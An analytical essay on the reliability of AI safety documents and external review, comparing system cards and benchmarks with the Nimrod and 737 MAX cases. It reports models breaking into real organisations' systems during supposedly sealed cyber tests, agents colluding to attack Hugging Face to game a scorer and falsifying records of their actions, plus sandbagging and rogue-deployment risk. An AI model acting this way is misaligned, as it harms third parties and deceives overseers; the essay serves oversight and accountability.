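The nearest AI case is much less serious, and the developer disclosed part of the problem. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version developers could download. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

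A careful reader could have noticed the discrepancy, because Meta called the entry an "experimental chat version" and mentioned the tuning in small print under a chart. Others became suspicious because the model on the leaderboard wrote differently from the one they had downloaded. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see for themselves. Readers could learn from the small print that the versions differed, but not that the difference accounted for about 30 places on the leaderboard.

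Developers can properly disclose when an evaluation used an earlier version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute. The first sentence of those results states that the Institute tested "early checkpoints", meaning versions saved before training had finished. Elsewhere, Anthropic used the final versions unless it noted otherwise. A reader can therefore ask whether later training might have improved the model's performance on the Institute's tests.

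### A condition that nobody had checked

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required finding a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, believed this too, but a misunderstanding between them had left the machines online.

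Models reached real systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed. In one incident, a model obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 real systems. Meta and Google later disclosed that some of their test environments had also reached real systems.

Mythos 5 caused one of the three incidents. Its system card, published about seven weeks before the disclosure, describes four of Anthropic's own tests of the model's cyber abilities. It covers the number of tasks and attempts, the grading, and the fact that Anthropic had switched the safeguards off, but not whether the machines could reach the internet. The false statement about isolation was in the instructions to the model rather than the card, and readers of the card had no particular reason to ask about it.

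Readers of the card had some warning about the model's behaviour. Anthropic wrote in the summary that Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals, and that it seemed to know these actions were wrong. Anthropic also rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low". A reader could reasonably have accepted both statements. Nothing in the card would have suggested that the model might already be able to act on real targets during its own safety tests.

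The evidence was in the transcripts. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which the model could have obtained internet access, and found six that had led to a break-in. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company explains that it had generally only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts after the tests. A sample would probably have missed runs this rare. If *k* of *N* runs are bad and someone checks a random fraction *f* of them, the chance of finding at least one bad run is approximately

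1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With six bad runs, a random check of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including one, and a check of 10,000 about a 36 per cent chance. A check would have needed more than 15,000 transcripts to be more likely than not to include one. Even then, the checker would have had to recognise what the model had done. It would have been quicker and more reliable to try to reach an outside address from one of the test machines before the tests began.

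On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to review its own transcripts. It began searching them two days later and had identified all three incidents by the following day, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The disclosure was also incomplete. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found some that the first search had missed, including those of a fourth incident, which took place in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. As with the mistaken answer about training, Anthropic found the error only when preparing evidence for an outside reviewer.

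In July, Anthropic had also said that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise, and had judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its later assessment, it withdrew the claim about belief. It had based that claim on the models' own written reasoning, and now thinks it should not have made such strong claims from that evidence. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

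Anthropic had, in effect, accepted a model's output about itself as accurate and reported it to readers. An outsider could have doubted that output in July, but couldn't have tested it without being able to rerun the model.

Anthropic's published risk rating lagged behind events. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, the day the company identified the three incidents, and still cites a "very low" alignment risk for Fable 5. Anthropic may well have finished that passage before anyone knew of the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its estimate to "low" in August, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the same new rating.

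According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. That is a sensible response to a surprise, but a reader who followed every step of the argument would have arrived at the rating Anthropic had just abandoned. The doubt came from something outside the argument, the discovery that the company could be wrong about its own test environments.

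### A test that rejected correct answers

For years, AI developers have reported scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks a model to change code to solve real problems from open-source software projects. Automated tests that the model cannot see then check whether the change works. Many of the original problems were unclear or had unfair tests, so in August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that it had paid 93 software developers to screen. This made it more carefully checked than most benchmarks.

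In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it no longer trusted SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test can require a function name that the problem never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

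The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the full set of 500. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because models usually passed them. Even so, a model that solved every problem correctly, but in its own way, could have scored as low as 84 per cent. A model that scored higher might have been a better programmer, or might have remembered what the tests required.

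OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. Its audit of that benchmark, also in 2026, found that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. With that many broken tasks, a published score of 60 per cent could mean that a model solved 86 per cent of the working tasks or only 43 per cent. If there were 100 tasks and the model failed all 30 broken ones, it solved 60 of the 70 that worked. If the broken tasks accepted any answer, it solved only 30 of the 70.

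If a test of a dangerous ability rejected correct answers as often as these benchmarks did, the developer could accurately report that the model failed the test and still underestimate what the model can do.

Nobody could have discovered these flaws from a system card. A card can list the number of problems, the prompts and the number of attempts without any sign that a correct answer would be marked wrong. But SWE-bench Verified is public, so outsiders could read a problem's tests and solve it themselves, and some did complain. Checking 138 problems this way takes many days of skilled work, and the natural place to look is among the problems that good models keep failing. OpenAI could find those easily because it runs the benchmark so often. Outsiders can't check a private test of biological or cyber abilities this way unless the developer allows it.

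Scores also continued to appear in system cards after the audit. The contents list of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 includes both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. By September, Anthropic had dropped Verified from the equivalent list but kept Pro. Keeping a flawed benchmark for a while can be reasonable, for example to compare a new model with older ones that took the same test, but readers need to know about the flaws to use the comparison.

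### A safety case for an aircraft that everyone thought was safe

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led the official review. In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he said the fire started when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

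The Nimrod's makers and operators had completed its safety case only about a year earlier. BAE Systems wrote much of it, a Ministry of Defence team managed it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In a passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

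Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's explanation that writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise because the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and another 30 per cent "Unclassified", so the safety case did not show that anyone had dealt with those hazards.

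The open hazards were listed in the document, unlike the extra boards in Celotex's test wall. A reader who knew nothing about aircraft could have found the main weakness by counting the entries marked "Open" and "Unclassified", but readers with the authority to reject the document never read them. BAE Systems did not tell its customer how many there were when it presented the work, according to the review, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading the company's reports.

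Counting would have shown that the work was unfinished, but not that fuel could reach a hot pipe. Someone had to examine the aircraft or its drawings with the possibility of a fire in mind to find that. The review also found errors of fact and analysis throughout the document, and a reader without access to the aircraft might have missed many of them.

In the Nimrod case, the writers' confidence made them careless, and they left evidence that they had started from their conclusion. A conclusion that comes first can also influence a document without leaving such obvious signs, as it may have done in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. A hazard that an engineer dismissed because the aircraft is "safe anyway" looks the same in a table as one dismissed after a month's work.

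The 30 years of safe flying were real evidence, which partly explains why the assumption was so persuasive. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes a point from the review that applies to any argument from past experience. Someone who looked only at past incidents could have called the *Challenger* shuttle or the Piper Alpha oil platform safe the day before its disaster.

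Haddon-Cave's report, published on 28 October 2009, made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. His remit covered how the armed forces compiled safety cases generally, not just the Nimrod's. Human Factors 101 quotes him as writing that there was "a yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety" in the wider system.

### An assessment of a weaker system

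Boeing's 737 MAX airliner has software called MCAS that can push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it.

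The *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had submitted to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still used the lower figure. By then, two of the aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor had made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing responded that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS before certifying the aircraft. The evidence partly supports this. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not. Boeing had not sent the agency any certification documents that described the change in detail.

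The original analysis may have been a good account of the system as it existed when Boeing's engineers wrote it. An engineer who fully understood it would have known why a movement of 0.6 degrees was tolerable, and could have said at once that 2.5 degrees at low speed was a different matter. But such a reader had not heard about the change, and the flight-test staff, who had, were not responsible for judging the safety analysis.

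Updating the figure would have improved the document but would not have corrected all of its reasoning. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement. When Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, it did not include the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

AI systems change much faster than airliners. Anthropic revised its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the card's date because it had changed how one of the safeguards worked. A changelog at the front listed each altered passage, so a reader who had relied on the first version could see which parts of the argument to reread. The FAA's certification engineers could not do this for MCAS.

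### How often such documents are sound

These cases are famous because something went wrong and someone investigated. Safety cases for aircraft that have never crashed don't get public inquiries, so these examples show how a document can mislead, but not how often this happens.

Counting accidents would not settle the question either. Airlines fly tens of millions of flights a year in aircraft that regulators approved on the basis of documents like Boeing's, and very few crash. That is good evidence that the system as a whole works, including its inspections, training and maintenance, but weaker evidence that the documents are accurate. The Nimrod flew safely for about a year after its owners accepted a seriously defective safety case, and it would have counted as a success until the fire.

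Better evidence comes from people who check documents or tests without waiting for a failure. There isn't much of it.

| What somebody checked | What they found | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ten widely used machine-learning test sets (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) | On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the answer keys were wrong | These were mostly simple labels for images, text and sound |
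| Anthropic's environments for training by trial and error, spring 2026 | Over 10 per cent had problems, from broken tasks to misconfiguration | The company checked its own work and used these for training, not for safety tests |
| Transcripts of Anthropic's recent internal tests of unreleased models | Various misconfigurations that models made use of, none of which led to a break-in outside | The company does not say how many |
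| Three published safety arguments from air traffic control and nuclear waste disposal (Greenwell and colleagues, 2006) | Faulty reasoning in all three | Three is a tiny sample, and a flawed argument can have a true conclusion |

The misconfigurations are probably the most useful of these findings for readers of system cards. They suggest that the three incidents disclosed in July were noticeable cases of a more common problem, in which test conditions differ from what the testers think, often without dramatic consequences. Even a harmless difference can change a score, and no one has an obvious reason to record it.

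METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments found faults but upheld the conclusions. They also provide some useful evidence here, since METR's choice of documents was not based on a known failure. The audits by Mahule and Chaudhury checked only public documents, so they could not have caught a test environment that was secretly online.

None of these studies compared a random sample of system cards or safety cases with the records of the tests behind them. Until someone does, we can't tell from Grenfell and the Nimrod whether safety documents are usually misleading or whether these were rare exceptions.

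### What better writing could have exposed

On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected two more mistakes in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card had called the alignment risk "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body, an inconsistency any careful reader could have noticed. Anthropic had also described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, although the published scores came from runs without that change. The description was clear and plausible, and only someone who knew which version of the grading had produced the scores could tell it was wrong.

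The larger cases divide in a similar way.

| Mismatch | What the writer could have put on the page | What somebody had to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The testers examined something else | The exact product or model tested, next to the one on sale | The test wall, or the model's behaviour after release |
| A condition was false | Who checked it, how and when | The network connection |
| The test was faulty | Sample tasks, with the rules for grading them | The tasks that good models kept failing |
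| The conclusion came first | The number of unresolved hazards, on the first page | The aircraft, and how engineers had reached their ratings |
| The system changed | The version assessed and every relevant change since | Design records from after the assessment |

Better writing would have helped most with the 737 MAX and the Nimrod. Somebody at Boeing knew both figures for MCAS, and a single updated document would have shown the change to the engineers responsible for assessing its risks. If the first page of the Nimrod safety case had stated that 70 per cent of the hazards were unresolved, the document would have been very hard to approve without reading further. That statement would have given someone a reason to keep looking, although it would not have revealed the hot pipe.

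A clearer document would also have fixed the problem with Meta's leaderboard entry, since one line only needed to move from the small print to the headline. With the building products, Arconic and Celotex had the facts and kept them from their readers, so a stricter template would mostly have given them more sections to fill in misleadingly. Exposing them took someone who could watch the tests or read the companies' emails.

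The faulty benchmarks and the open internet connections needed inspection for a different reason: the writers did not know about the problems either. OpenAI could not have reported flaws in SWE-bench Verified before it looked for them. If Anthropic had written in its card that the test machines were isolated, it would have been sincere but wrong, and readers would have been worse off than with no statement.

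Asking for better writing can still lead to an inspection. A developer can copy a statement that the machines were offline from last year's report, but if the report must say who tried to connect to an outside address, on which date, and what happened, someone has to try it. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the machines are isolated before every cyber evaluation.

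## Ways to give reviewers access to the process

A partner company can check for itself whether the test machines are offline, which a reader of the system card cannot do. Developers can give outside reviewers access to the evaluation process in at least six ways, listed here roughly from least to most access.

| Form of access | What the reviewer receives | A doubt it can settle | Main cost | How it can fail |
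|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released test code and sample transcripts | The tasks, the grading rules and a few full records of runs | Whether the tasks and grading make sense | Later models may learn the answers from published tests | The developer picks flattering transcripts |
| Staff interviews | Answers from the people who did the work | Whether the written account matches what they remember | Staff time and a risk of leaks | Employees who fear for their jobs say little |
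| Controlled access to confidential evidence | Internal documents, data and logs | Whether a claim has unpublished evidence behind it | Secure working space, legal agreements and a lot of reading | The company limits the questions or what reaches the public |
| Rechecking a sample | Randomly chosen results and the means to grade or run them again | Whether the reported numbers are accurate | Skilled work on every item | The sample is too small, or the recheck repeats the original fault |
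| The reviewer's own tests | The model itself, ideally with its written reasoning | Whether the developer's tests missed something | Expert time and computing | The reviewer's tests are also too weak |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | A desk, internal tools and daily contact with staff | Whether the company does what its documents claim | Greater exposure of secrets, and few qualified people | The evaluators adopt the company's outlook, or the company ends the arrangement |

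### Test code, sample transcripts and interviews

Google DeepMind published the code for the tests behind its safety case on scheming, so readers can look for mistakes in the grading or run the same tasks on a newer model. But readers can't learn from the code why success at these tasks would matter. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that, to understand this, the outside reviewers wanted the engineering documents that normally come before a safety case, such as a list of hazards and an estimate of each risk. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had written any of these documents.

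Sample transcripts can show readers something they had not considered. In the example about X, one transcript of a refusal would have shown readers that the model sometimes refused, but not that it had refused 100 times.

In interviews, employees can mention things nobody thought to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She was criticising OpenAI's rules for outside assessors. One assessor, Apollo Research, can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

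Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo has independent evidence, according to terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell the public so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule could keep a mistaken casual remark from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish the unprompted admissions that make interviews useful.

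Employees may have other reasons to be cautious. thezvi notes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The blogger takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage others from talking.

### Confidential evidence

How much a confidential review can establish depends on what the company provides. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with access only to the company's internal version of the August 2026 report. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic could have vetoed it. They could criticise redacted arguments but had no underlying data to check them against.

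METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. Anthropic shared the private report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

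The accompanying study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the access changed the reviewers' minds. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this progress, so public readers can't judge for themselves how long the acceleration is likely to last.

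### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face logs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, read the agents' records on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three found in more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

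A good summary could have given the main facts. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which suggested why they joined. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

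A reviewer who knows only that agents hacked a company to cheat on a test might recommend better security. If the reviewer also knows that the test included impossible tasks, they can ask how many other tests contain such tasks and whether agents behave differently when they have an honest way to give up. The logs can't prove that the impossible tasks caused the attack, but they give the reviewer a specific explanation to investigate.

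The investigators also found clear signs in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, that an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. All the cases they saw were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But the AI system that searched for such cases missed some, and more extensive falsification might have been harder to notice. A reviewer who asks for transcripts therefore also needs to know whether the model could have altered them.

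Even with the raw records, the investigators needed time and further help. OpenAI gave them two days, then invited them back twice and provided more complete data. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent. The transcripts were too long to read unaided, so the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. This used about $400,000 of free computing credit over six days.

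The agreement covered seven questions. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could not run the main model involved. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of deterring companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

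These limits drew criticism in the comments on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, required by law if companies would not agree. METR itself had proposed a broader inquiry to look for causes in specific training runs and assess whether the planned remedies would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

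### Rechecking a random sample

Reviewers may not need to read every transcript to check whether a reported score is accurate. Suppose a developer grades 200 runs and reports 36 successes, or 18 per cent, when 20 per cent would count as dangerous. A reviewer then regrades 20 of the runs, chosen at random. If 10 per cent of the original grades are wrong, the reviewer has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If 2 per cent are wrong, the chance falls to about 35 per cent.

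In the second case there are four wrong grades, and the reviewer misses them only if all four are among the 180 runs left unchecked. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197) ≈ 0.35

Four errors are enough to matter here, because if the developer marked four successes as failures, the true total is 40, which is exactly 20 per cent. The reviewer would have to check 105 runs, more than half, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking 20 of the 164 reported failures, instead of 20 drawn from all the runs, would raise the chance from 35 to about 41 per cent, because only mistakes among the failures could make the reported score too low.

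Finding no errors in 20 runs is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if 26 of the 200 grades (13 per cent) were wrong, about one such check in 19 would find no errors.

All these figures assume that every run has the same chance of selection. If the developer chooses the 20 runs, it could pick only correctly graded ones, and the reviewer would have no chance of finding an error, however many the other runs contained. Even an honest employee asked for some good examples will probably choose complete transcripts that are easy to follow, while grading mistakes may be more common in messy ones. The developer should therefore give the reviewer a numbered list of every run, including any it discarded, and the reviewer should then pick from it at random.

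Regrading a transcript checks the original attempt, while rerunning the task produces a new one. If a model solves a task 30 per cent of the time, its second result will differ from its first 42 per cent of the time, even if nobody made a mistake. Reruns are better for checking whether the published method produces roughly the published score. They might have exposed Anthropic's mistaken description of how it graded BenchCAD, for example. But rerunning a faulty test usually reproduces the fault. The broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified would mark the same correct answers wrong, and a model that sandbagged the first time could do so again.

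Outside organisations could also run the tests from the start. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that AI companies hand their internal tests to such organisations, which would keep the questions secret and share the results. Its precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part although the tests are voluntary. But an outside tester needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, whereas a crash-test body can buy a car from a showroom.

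### Tests of the reviewer's own

Reviewers who run their own tests don't have to accept the developer's view of what to measure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran without the companies' involvement. METR does this only after a model's release, too late to affect the release decision. To test unreleased models, it needs the developer's cooperation.

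Cooperation can also provide evidence that a score alone can't. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). If the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, such a review gives direct evidence about sandbagging, which remained in doubt after 100 failed runs at stage four.

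METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It combined METR's own tests with unpublished information from the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and described what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

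METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It needed tests of the models to judge what the agents could do, and information from the companies to judge whether anyone would stop them. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious attempts to find and stop it.

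A reader can tell from this that the most important change would be for agents to become more capable while security stays the same. That would weaken the reassuring part of the conclusion, and METR expected it to happen within months. The report also covered models that the companies used internally, which may never have a system card. METR has since carried out a second exercise covering August to October 2026.

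The companies could not veto the public report, but they had other ways to limit it. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. The companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. It also tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a customer or regulator could not use the report to work out which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

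### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers with temporary access depend on knowing what to ask for. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, who would check whether the company followed its safety commitments and would report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

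Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does and to publish their evidence and reasoning. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly like those Anthropic's risk assessment teams use.

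OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. The most extensive arrangement described so far is with Apollo Research, which set out its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The two arrangements differ most in scope and in the rules for talking to staff.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
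| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves employees in advance |
| Publication | No prior approval, with redactions limited to a few categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

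The other assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

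Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though such checks were a central purpose of the original proposal. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. On the published terms, the critics are right that the assessors do not yet have employee-like access. The assessors could still settle important questions, since few outsiders have ever been able to examine a developer's training data and partly trained models.

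That evidence is particularly relevant to safety cases for training runs, because the developer has to make them before there is a finished model to test. OpenAI discussed such cases in a September post. The company says the embedded assessments complement its safety cases, and Transluce will receive some of the documents.

Anthropic gives some evaluators more freedom than others. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers. In the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only organisation in the top tier, can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Its embedded researchers must keep what they learn from most of their METR colleagues.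 Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, so they can't catch its mistakes.

### Accords and audit laws

Both companies could end these arrangements, since no law required them to give the evaluators access. They also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and, as NDTV Profit reported at the time, legally unenforceable. OpenAI cites it as one reason for its new assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord's promise is easier to keep than Altman's earlier one because it does not specify how much the evaluator gets to see.

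State laws are starting to require more than published documents. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from January 2027. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, supports that law and two California bills about the auditors themselves. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and set rules for their independence and transparency. SB 813 would set up a process to designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September and were on their way to the governor. Lehane would prefer federal rules, so that the same standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access applied everywhere.

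Registration can exclude auditors who are unqualified or have a financial interest in the result, but it does not by itself give a qualified auditor anything to inspect. An auditor who only has to confirm that a company followed its own safety policy might need little more than the company's records, and could approve a company that faithfully followed a weak policy.

Courts can sometimes obtain information that evaluators can't. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI can't refuse to cooperate with a lawsuit as it could with an evaluator, but courts usually examine events only after something has gone wrong.

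### Whether an auditor only moves the trust

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, gave the classic criticism of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Auditing can then become a ritual that reassures the public without informing it much, and people tend to respond to a failed audit by asking for more audits.

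An AI auditor could just as easily confirm that a company has a monitoring policy, trained staff and a signed form for every alert, without finding out whether the monitors catch anything. Similarly, QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it. A reader who accepted that approval was trusting QinetiQ instead of BAE Systems and understood no more about the aircraft.

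The auditor may also be too close to the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, and that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have the authority of the state, while METR's access depends on Anthropic.

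METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one common source of pressure on auditors. But it accepts free model access and computing credit, and it can't do much of its work without the companies' goodwill. METR admits that it left some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report, which is evidence that this dependence affects what it publishes, if only slightly.

The best reply to Power is that an auditor can publish its reasons for others to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditors can't simply "verify" companies' claims about loss-of-control risk, because the science is too immature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so she wants the evidence itself made public instead of another expert's opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR and was one of the investigators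 who read the Hugging Face logs, but she wrote in a personal capacity.

METR's November review is a good test of this reply. METR openly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed the warning threshold. Cotra went further than her own organisation and said that, from her reading of the study, they appeared to have crossed it. Outsiders could compare the two views with the published estimate and its range of 1.3 to 3. Readers of the Hugging Face investigation can also check whether the quoted reasoning supports the motive the investigators describe. Both reports give outsiders more evidence to argue about than an audit that only reassured people would.

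The reply is much weaker where the company has removed the evidence. Outsiders cannot check METR's analysis of what might slow Anthropic's progress, because Anthropic redacted it. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions would help readers see how much they are taking on trust, but not whether that trust is deserved. Another evaluator with the same access could recheck a random sample of METR's judgements, as METR might recheck a developer's grades, but at present Anthropic would have to agree to give that access.
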